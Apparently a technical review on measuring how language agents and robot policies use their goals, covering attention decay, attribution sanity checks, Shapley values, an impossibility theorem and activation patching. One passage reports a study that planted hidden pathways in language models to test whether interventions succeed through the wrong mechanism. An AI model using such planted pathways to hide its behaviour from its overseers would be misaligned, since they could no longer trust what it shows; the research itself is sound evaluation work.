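Language-model agents often receive their goal in a system prompt or a task description at the start of a long text. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured the total share of attention on the system prompt, which decays as a conversation grows, and proposed boosting that share to counter the decay.

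The share of attention on goal tokens inevitably falls somewhat as a conversation gets longer. If attention is spread evenly, a 100-token prompt gets 10% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 10,000-token one, even though each prompt token still gets an even share. Length alone is also a weak explanation for why agents drift from their goals. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether the growing distance from the system message was responsible, and nearly all the drift scores were much lower in a test designed to isolate distance than in the original experiment.

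Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, avoided the length problem by measuring attention per token on fixed texts. They fine-tuned seven open models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, to imitate successful agents in three text environments (household tasks, science experiments and online shopping). At eight points from the start to the end of training, they ran the same 500 prompts and responses per environment through each model and averaged the attention from response tokens to each token of the task description. This average fell overall during training, while attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most attention heads had less attention on the task description at the end of training than at the start.

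Liu and colleagues overstate this result when they write that it directly shows a reduced reliance on the task, because later tokens may already contain information about the task, as they acknowledge. They therefore also replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong, and counted how often the model still took that action. In the household environment, this rate rose in all seven models, from 0.6–6.0% before training to 14.3–55.0% after it.

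The two measures agree on the general trend but not in every case. Llama-3.2-3B on the shopping tasks was the only combination where fewer than half the heads (47.9%) attended less to the task, yet its rate of wrong actions rose from 2.3% to 17.9%. For Qwen3-4B on the same tasks, 65.0% of heads attended less, but the rate fell slightly, from 10.0% to 8.6%. A perfect match would be surprising, because the share of heads measures how widespread a decline is rather than how large.

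The replacement test also revealed a failure that someone reading the model's written reasoning could easily miss. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restate the task before every action. Its attention to the task description still fell, and it kept repeating actions that no longer fit. In one household episode, it correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

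## Checks on whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the network's output depends on. Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained policy, so researchers have to test attribution methods indirectly. It makes sense to start with quick checks that can rule a method out, and to run the checks that need thousands of robot episodes only on methods that pass.

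### Randomizing the weights

If an attribution score reflects what a network has learned, randomizing the learned weights should change it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights progressively, from the output layer back toward the input, and compared the attribution map at each stage with the original. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

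For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This can happen when some inputs are much larger than others. Suppose the goal vector is (10, 0.1) and the trained policy's gradient is (0.3, 0.5), so gradient times input gives scores of 3 and 0.05. A randomized policy with gradient (−0.4, 0.2) gives −4 and 0.02. The first coordinate ranks highest both times because its input is 100 times larger, although its sign has changed. Pooling rules that discard signs have the same weakness, so a goal's share needs to be compared with its share in an untrained network, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

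Passing the randomization test is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a common measure of similarity between maps gives uncorrelated noise a nearly perfect result. Noise therefore helps gradients pass. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highest-ranked parts of each image and measured how much the classifier's confidence dropped, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients.

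Binder and colleagues also found that randomizing a layer can leave much of the network's behavior intact. In a network with skip connections, which carry information around a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after randomization were still correlated, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Transformers have skip connections too, so a VLA's attributions might be faithful and still change little when one layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

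Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages the maps over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This narrowed the largest gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other randomizes the whole network and checks whether the attribution scores become more disordered, so it needs no similarity measure. No attribution method was consistently best on this second check.

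A test that randomizes "the whole network" may still leave some of a transformer's trained weights in place. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, randomizes a vision transformer but keeps the trained projections that produce its queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, so a test of whether attention measures goal use should randomize those projections too.

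Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, also applied the test to agents trained on four Atari games. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, which blurs patches of the screen, depended little on the weights of the output layer, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. The dependence became much stronger when Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's output instead of combining the changes in all the outputs. Using black patches instead of blurred ones made little difference, so the flaw was in how the method combined the changes in the outputs.

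### Policies that ignore or follow the goal

A random network can't do the task, so it differs from a trained policy in many ways besides goal use. A more informative comparison is with a competent network that relies on a different input. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes this comparison using images that contain two objects, with one network trained to classify the first object and another trained to classify the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The choice of task may therefore partly explain guided backpropagation's earlier failure.

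The equivalent test for goal use compares two policies with the same architecture, trained on the same scenes. One learns from demonstrations that pair each scene with several goals, so it has to follow the goal to do well. The other learns from the same demonstrations with random instructions. Researchers should draw a new random instruction each time a demonstration comes up in training, because a network can memorize fixed random pairings, as Adebayo and colleagues' classifiers did when they learned more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels. Disconnecting the instruction instead would make the test too easy for gradients, which would be zero by construction. Researchers can then swap goals to confirm that the first policy follows its goal and the second ignores it.

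An attribution method fails if it gives similar scores to a policy that follows its goal and one that ignores it. Suppose the goal's share of the attribution is 30% for the first policy and 28% for the second, and varies by five points between training runs. A share of 29% in a third policy would then be uninformative. If the shares were 30% and 5%, a share of 8% would suggest weak goal use, at least for that architecture.

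A method can separate the two extremes without showing where the boundary between them lies. In the two-kitchen example, gradient times input gives the goal a share of 0% for weights (1, 0) and 100% for weights (0, 1). With weights (0.7, 0.3), the share is 30% and the arm still reaches for the wrong cup after a swap, while with (0.4, 0.6) the share is 60% and the arm reaches for the right one. The boundary is at 50% in this example, but for a real network researchers would have to find it by testing policies between the extremes.

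### Changing the reference, the pooling and the seed

The next check is whether the conclusion stays the same when researchers vary choices they could reasonably have made differently. In the earlier pooling example, the goal's share ranged from 12% to 89% for the same gradients. If changing the pooling rule reverses the ranking of two policies, the scores don't show which one relies more on its goal.

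Changing the reference goal needs more care. Scores measured against an empty instruction can disagree with scores measured against another request without either being wrong, because the first show the effect of having a goal at all and the second show the effect of having this goal rather than another. A fairer test uses several references of the same kind, such as requests for each of the other objects in the scene.

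Averaging over noise draws covers only one trained policy, and a different training seed produces a different policy. A claim about an architecture or training method therefore requires retraining with other seeds, though a claim about one checkpoint doesn't.

Beylier and colleagues keep the test inputs fixed throughout training, so any change in the scores must come from the weights. They also check whether different attribution methods agree, which is more convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. For example, plain gradients, gradient times input and gradients averaged over a little noise would all miss the goal's effect on the saturated policy.

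### Deleting and keeping the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test removes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest. If the attribution correctly ranks the inputs that drive the action, the action should change quickly. An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, which should quickly bring back the original action. An attribution fails these tests if its ranking does no better than a random one.

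Huber and colleagues show how much the result depends on what replaces the pixels. They ran insertion tests on 1,000 states from each game, using either black or random noise as the replacement. The scores below are for Pac-Man and measure how well the restored pixels recover the agent's estimate of the action's value.

| Ranking | Black pixels in the test | Random pixels in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
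| Black patches moved over the screen | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.85 |

These maps largely measured sensitivity to a particular kind of damage to the image. They did far better than random in the black-pixel test but worse than random in the random-pixel test. When Huber and colleagues made the maps with gray patches instead, the score in the random-pixel test rose to 2.98, but the score in the black-pixel test fell to about the level of a random ranking.

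Deleting part of an input often produces an input unlike anything the network saw in training, so a drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. When the deleted part is the goal, the problem is worse if its replacement acts as a different request, as an empty instruction can.

One reply is to retrain the network on inputs with the top-ranked parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This is a poor test of goal use because the retrained network can learn to rely on other cues. Like Lian and colleagues' training without instructions, it shows whether a task requires the goal but not whether the original policy uses it. Trying several replacements for the removed parts leaves the policy unchanged, and the result is more convincing if each replacement produces a similar ranking.

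### IMPACT-VLA and Shapley values

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) applies these ideas to a robot policy in closed loop. The method scores each input by its effect on whether the robot eventually succeeds, not on the next action. Kim and Park tested OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

For each task, they took one successful episode and divided it into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed markedly. The policy has four input channels: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. Each channel in each phase forms one block, giving 12 to 24 blocks per task. They then reran the episode from the same start, replacing some blocks with an average image, an average robot state or an empty instruction. Each replacement could alter everything the robot saw and did afterward.

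Each block's score is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Researchers add the blocks back in a random order, record how much the success rate rises when each one returns, and average over many orders. Suppose the only two blocks are the early instruction and the late wrist camera. The robot's success rate is 0 with neither block or with only the instruction, 0.2 with only the camera, and 1 with both. The instruction contributes 0 when added first and 0.8 when added second, so its value is 0.4. The camera contributes 0.2 when added first and 1 when added second, so its value is 0.6. As with integrated gradients, the scores sum to the total change in success rate, which is 1 here.

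Exact values for 20 blocks would require testing about a million combinations, so Kim and Park sampled 128 orders. This takes 2,688 episodes for a task with 20 blocks and roughly 78,000 for all 30 tasks with one kind of replacement. In a simulated game where they could compute exact values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

The most important channel changed between neighboring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered mainly in the early phases, and the wrist camera and robot state became more important later. This is plausible because the robot's progress soon reveals which of the suite's tasks it is doing. On LIBERO-Object, the wrist camera was relatively important early and the fixed camera toward the end.

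Kim and Park tested the rankings by replacing or keeping the top one to five blocks and rerunning the episodes. Higher scores are better in both columns, and 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| How the method ranks blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
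| Loss of success when replacing one block | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
| Random order | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

IMPACT-VLA did clearly better than measuring the immediate change in the action on both tests. It had no clear advantage over Shapley values computed within each phase on either test, or over replacing one block at a time on the deletion test. Replacing one block at a time is simpler and needs far fewer episodes, so it may be enough for finding blocks whose removal causes failure.

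Insertion scores were low for every method, which is unsurprising because keeping only five of 20 blocks removes most of the robot's inputs. The comparison somewhat favors IMPACT-VLA, since its rankings come from closed-loop success under the same replacements that the tests use. The immediate change in the action doesn't measure closed-loop success. Still, if the aim is to predict what makes a robot fail, this is a limitation of measures based on a single action, and gradients are likely to share it.

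Replacing one block at a time can miss redundant inputs, because the robot may still succeed when either one is missing. When Kim and Park replaced the earlier block in pairs that seemed to overlap, the later block's average contribution rose from 0.025 to 0.082. In most of the overlapping pairs where this replacement pushed the robot off course, the later block helped it succeed without returning it to its original path.

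Shapley values give redundant inputs some credit, which can mislead in the opposite direction. In the earlier example f = g + s − gs, they split the credit equally between the goal and the scene, as integrated gradients do with the reference (0, 0).

Kim and Park repeated the attribution with gray, blurred and noisy images, and the rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82. However, they varied only the camera inputs and always replaced the instruction with an empty string, so the language result on LIBERO-Goal hasn't had the same check. The study also covers only one policy in simulation, with phases taken from a single successful episode per task.

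### The impossibility theorem

All the checks so far test particular scores on particular networks. A theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, places a limit on what some methods can guarantee. It has four main premises:

- The method is complete, so its scores sum to the output minus the average output at the reference.
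- The method is linear, which here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and attention weights don't.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least some of the reference lies outside the range of changes that the researcher is asking about.
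- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The question is how the output changes when one input, or a group of inputs, moves a little from its actual value. Suppose a goal is a single number with an actual value of 1 and a reference of 0, and a researcher wants to know what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. Three policies could give these action scores:

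| Policy | g = 0 | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat near 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rising near 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Falling near 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All three receive the same attribution because completeness depends only on the values at 0 and 1, so we can't tell from the score whether a slightly larger goal would raise the action, lower it or leave it unchanged. The proof generalizes this example. It uses networks in which each input contributes separately, so by linearity each input can be handled on its own. Changing the network outside the range of interest can then produce any attribution, whatever the network does inside that range.

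"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Imagine a test that looks only at the attribution and decides whether the output responds to an input. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a response, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports none, each taken for the network on which the test does worst. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and always answering "it responds" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So no test based on these scores can guarantee a better tradeoff than one that doesn't use the network. The theorem doesn't imply that the scores are random or wrong half the time on trained networks, so Dunion and Albrecht's warning about guessing is broader than the result they cite.

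Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst cases are rare in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, then used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. Single pixels are a hard test because one pixel rarely matters much, so the image results are probably weaker evidence about attribution to a whole instruction than about attribution to its smallest parts.

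Despite the theorem, plain gradients can still work for questions about sufficiently small changes, and all the methods work on linear networks. Further assumptions about the network or the data could allow stronger guarantees. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes assigning scores to groups of inputs, and proves that this can represent some simple functions of correlated inputs for which separate scores fail.

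The theorem is also consistent with the fact that integrated gradients from one goal to another sum to the goal-swap effect. That sum measures the difference in output between the two endpoints, while the theorem concerns changes that stop short of the reference. The theorem does apply when someone uses one word's score to infer what a different word in its place would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions more directly by running the network on many changed inputs. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90% without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the inputs. Testing goals usually takes far fewer runs because a scene has only a few feasible goals. In Jiang and colleagues' scenes with six possible targets, computing the action for each target with the same four noise draws takes 24 runs per recorded frame.

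## Gradient attributions compared with interventions

The most direct way to check a gradient score is to make the change whose effect it estimates. Researchers first did this with game-playing agents by altering the game, and more recently with robot policies by altering activations inside the network.

### Claims about Atari agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen surveyed how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. Of the 90 papers they surveyed, 11 used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents' behavior. All 46 claims treated the highlighted regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also gave a reason for the agent's actions. Only three of the claims were supported by a further experiment. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

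Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which results in behavior B." For a robot, the claim might be that the word "ketchup" is salient, so the policy has learned to find the named object, so the arm will reach for the milk if the instruction names the milk instead. The claim is testable because the prediction about the arm can turn out to be false.

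They tested three such claims by changing the state of a game rather than its pixels. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object, so the game still draws the altered screens by its usual rules. For each claim, they computed one set of maps from gradients, one by blurring the screen and one by masking objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and people often say that agents learn to aim through a gap, or tunnel, in the bricks. The maps did highlight a tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the strength of the highlighting changed with the tunnel's position. The original map was therefore poor evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels. They measured changes in the map, not in the paddle's movement, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels.

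In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or setting it to random numbers. This changed the agent's reward, usually because it died earlier, but the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same. For the object saliency maps, the changes in reward and saliency had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.27.

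This result undermines the inference from similar maps to similar behavior more than it undermines the maps themselves. The maps indicated that the displayed score affected the agent's actions, and changing the score did change the actions. A correct gradient can also stay constant while behavior changes, as in the toy policy a = 0.7s + 0.3g.

The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, as they appeared to do to people watching the maps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency in the object maps was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

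### Saliency maps of learned reward functions

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) had more success with saliency in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, which examined networks trained to predict an agent's reward. In a small grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the block when it reaches it, so the true reward depends on the block's position before the move and the agent's position after it. Yet the gradient was large mainly for the pixels of the state after the move.

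They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, predicting a reward whenever it saw no goal block. They confirmed this with handmade inputs. When they deleted the block, the network predicted a reward of about 1. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of the two, it predicted about 0.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the maps highlighted the score display, and the predictions became much noisier once Michaud and colleagues removed it. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to help, the maps highlighted the ball instead, and removing the display made no difference. In both games, the maps correctly indicated whether the display mattered.

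They were much worse at predicting what an agent would do. Michaud and colleagues trained one agent on the faulty reward and another on the true reward, in a version of the grid world with goal blocks in both corners. The predicted rewards were badly wrong there, but the two agents did almost equally well. Many different reward functions lead to the same behavior. Doubling every reward, for example, changes every nonzero output of the network without changing the agent's best choices.

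### Activation patching and attribution patching

Changing a game or an instruction shows that an input matters, but not where in the network it takes effect. To find out, researchers use activation patching. They run the policy with the original instruction and with an altered one, keeping the observation and noise fixed, and record the activations. They then repeat the altered run, but replace the activation h at one location with its value from the original run:

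patching effect = y(altered run with the original h) − y(altered run)

A large effect means that this activation carries information about the instruction that the rest of the network uses. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient in the altered run:

estimate = (original h − altered h) · ∂y/∂h

Suppose h is 0 in the altered run and 1 in the original, and the rest of the network computes y = h − ½h². The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1, while the exact effect is 0.5. If the original h is 3 instead, the estimate is 3 but the exact effect is −1.5, so the estimate can have the wrong sign when the change in h is large enough.

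Activation patching takes an additional forward pass for each location, while attribution patching covers all locations with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP\** that a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter language model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, each of which would need its own forward pass with activation patching.

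### Instruction changes in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5

Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to versions of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks. They altered the instructions for their 10,000 sampled time steps in the five ways listed earlier, from synonyms to an empty string, and tested nouns and verbs separately. They skipped any change that didn't fit an instruction, so the results for directions come only from tasks whose instructions mention one.

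The experiment patched the attention output in each layer of the action module and measured the squared error between the predicted velocity and the original demonstration. The effects therefore show that the attention output influences the predicted velocity, but not whether that velocity follows the goal.

According to the gradient estimates, reversed directions had the largest effects in both models, mainly at layer 1 in π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T N1.7. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, while GR00T N1.7 was slightly more sensitive to nouns. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object, which makes the task impossible, had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which leaves the task unchanged.

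Wulff and Cangelosi then used exact patching on a selection of layers and compared the two sets of effects.

| Correlation between estimated and exact effects | Pearson | Spearman (ranks only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The gradient estimate is a good substitute for patching in GR00T N1.7 but close to useless in π0.5. The p-values for π0.5 imply about 63 pairs of effects. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would run from about −0.16 to 0.33, and even the upper limit would mean poor agreement with patching.

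The worst errors in π0.5 involved reversed directions. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the gradient estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were strongly negative, roughly −0.05 to −0.35. A negative effect means that restoring the original activation reduces the error, as it should if the layer carries useful information about direction.

These errors undermine some of the paper's other conclusions. The finding that π0.5 is more sensitive to verbs than nouns comes from gradient estimates, which did not track the exact effects in that model. The claim that GR00T N1.7 is more sensitive to language overall also relies on gradient estimates, which underestimated most of the effects in π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi maintain that the broad trend of early layers mattering most still holds. The exact results support this, most clearly for GR00T N1.7.

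In GR00T N1.7, reversing the directions in an instruction hardly altered the overall arrangement of a layer's activations, even though it had some of the largest effects on the prediction. A small shift in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that a change of goal doesn't matter.

### Curvature, saturation and cancellation

A gradient follows a straight line, so it misses any curvature between the patched activation and the output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the main part of the error as

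error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of y. In the example y = h − ½h², H is −1, so the error is −0.5 for a change of 1 and −4.5 for a change of 3. Tripling the change makes the error nine times as large.

Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the network's later response rather than from the component they patched. In their tests on language models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Looking only at the patched component therefore won't show whether its estimate is reliable.

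This fits Wulff and Cangelosi's explanation for π0.5, that nonlinear steps accumulate between an early layer and the output. But depth alone can't explain the difference between the models, because GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers in its action module and π0.5 has 18. Patch size alone can't explain it either. Kramár and colleagues warn that gradients may work less well for whole layers than for single neurons or heads, but Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole attention outputs in both models.

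The squared-error score is also curved, but in the wrong direction to explain the result. Reducing an error from 1 to 0 changes the squared error by −1, while the gradient predicts −2. If the rest of the network were linear, the exact effect could never be lower than the estimate. For reversed directions in π0.5, the exact effect was much lower, so the network must respond nonlinearly. It is unclear why π0.5 does so more than GR00T N1.7.

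Saturated attention, which resembles the saturated policy discussed earlier, often causes such errors. Suppose a head divides its attention between the tokens for two cups, and the first has a score 8 higher than the second. The first token's weight is 0.9997, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the difference in scores is about 0.0003. If the original instruction reverses the difference to −8, the weight falls by almost 1, but the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.005. A head that switches completely from one object to another can therefore receive almost no attribution.

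An estimate can also be wrong because two large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the action directly and subtracts 0.95 through later layers, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 5%, it gives −0.9975, and the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

### When later layers compensate

Later layers can compensate for what a patch removes. Even exact patching can therefore miss a component that the network normally uses, because the output may barely change. In language models, for example, backup attention heads can take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

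Wulff and Cangelosi suggest compensation as a reason for the negative effects they found in some late layers. Under their formula, however, an effect is negative whenever the original activation helps, which is the ordinary case. The positive effects are the ones that need explaining, because they imply that the altered instruction brought the prediction closer to the demonstration. The plots may simply use the opposite sign from the formula.

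Whether patching detects a component can also depend on the direction of the copy. Researchers can restore an original activation in the altered run, as Wulff and Cangelosi did, or put an altered activation into the original run. Take two components, m and b, which are both 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered one:

| How the output depends on m and b | Effect of restoring m | Effect of removing m |
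| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are necessary: y = mb | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough: y = m + b − mb | 1 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. This term can be large when the two inputs produce very different activations and the later layers are strongly curved.

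The two patching directions can rank a language model's attention heads differently. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings in GPT-2 small were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task that changed the names in a sentence more substantially, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Changing one object's name in an instruction is therefore probably safer than deleting the instruction, and patching in both directions would show whether the choice of direction matters.

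### Correcting the gradient estimates

Kramár and colleagues improved attribution patching to handle saturation and cancellation, and called the new version AtP\*. For saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the two-cup example, this correctly gives a fall of almost 1 in the attention weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

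To correct for cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, and rescale the average. Blocking the layer responsible for the −0.95 leaves the direct effect of 1.00, so the component no longer looks unimportant. This takes one backward pass per layer, or 18 for π0.5's action expert. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the result can't show whether a component pushes the action toward or away from the requested object.

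They tested the method on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried, and the corrections recovered many that it had missed. They evaluated the rankings rather than the sizes of the estimates because they intended researchers to patch the top-ranked components exactly afterward. Exact patching exposes inflated estimates, but it doesn't find important components that were ranked too low to be patched. To bound how much they might have missed, they also patched random groups of the remaining components.

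Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by computing the curvature term and adding it. For large changes, they split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
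| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

The correction works very well for GPT-2, but a single step doubles the error for Pythia-410M because the changes are too large for one step. The results for Gemma are odd because two different methods end up at about 41% error, although completeness implies that a gradient averaged along the whole patch should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either the path needs many more steps, or the gradients and the exact patches weren't measuring quite the same change.

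A more basic problem is that correcting one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching it exactly takes a single forward pass. If the doubtful components are known, it is better to patch them. The curvature term is more useful for understanding why an estimate is wrong.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the extra computation for exact patches instead. Errors on one prompt often have the same sign, so they patch a small, varied sample of components, find the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. If the sampled errors are −0.03, −0.05 and −0.06, for example, every unchecked estimate goes down by 0.05. They use their remaining passes to check the components with the largest estimates.

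On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The gains were larger when the researchers averaged over many prompts of the same kind, because the estimate for each component tended to be wrong in the same way each time. Corrections learned from separate prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task. Such corrections could suit robot policies, since researchers often test one instruction change on thousands of recorded frames. They would help only if a layer's error stays similar as the robot moves through a task, which tests on language models can't show.

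### Activations the network never produces

All of these comparisons treat the results of exact patching as correct. But patching can put a network in a state that no real input produces, and its response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. They also found unnatural activations when they applied several common methods to real networks.

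Some of these departures are harmless, because moving the activation in that direction doesn't affect the output of the later layers. Others can activate pathways that the network never uses on real inputs. The patch may then produce the behavior that a researcher expected, but through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. They added such pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a hidden pathway. Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges and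 measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better, but it often failed when the pathway kept every neuron within its range.

The problem seems rare in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% for one set of interventions on one task. Liu and Chen had optimized those interventions to succeed without using the directions that the model normally uses. Copying a recorded activation involves no such optimization, so it carries less risk.

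Patching one layer of a robot policy can still create an unnatural combination of activations. If that layer's activation comes from a run with "left" and all the others come from a run with "right", each is natural by itself, but the policy may never have encountered the mixture. The gradient predicted the effect of patching poorly in π0.5, but that doesn't prove that the patch shows how π0.5 normally handles direction words. Swapping the whole instruction avoids the mixture but doesn't show which layer was responsible.

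## Attention compared with interventions

Researchers can check attention weights, like gradients, by changing the instruction or blocking part of the network and observing what the robot does. In several experiments from late 2026, attention to the instruction or the named object poorly predicted the robot's behavior.

### Steady attention while the response fades

Li and colleagues found that early in the two-bowl task, π0 and π0.5 stop following a changed instruction. A simple explanation could be that the policies stop attending to the instruction. To check this, Li and colleagues took runs in which the instruction never changed and tracked both the transmission ratio ρ, which is the fraction of the required change in action that a new instruction produces, and the total attention from the action tokens to the instruction, relative to its value at the start.

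| Step | ρ for π0 | ρ for π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The action tokens' attention to the instruction stayed between 0.92 and 1.20 times its initial level throughout. At step 20, a new instruction moved π0.5's action almost no distance toward the new bowl (the 95% interval for ρ is −0.02 to 0.04), which someone monitoring attention alone would not have noticed.

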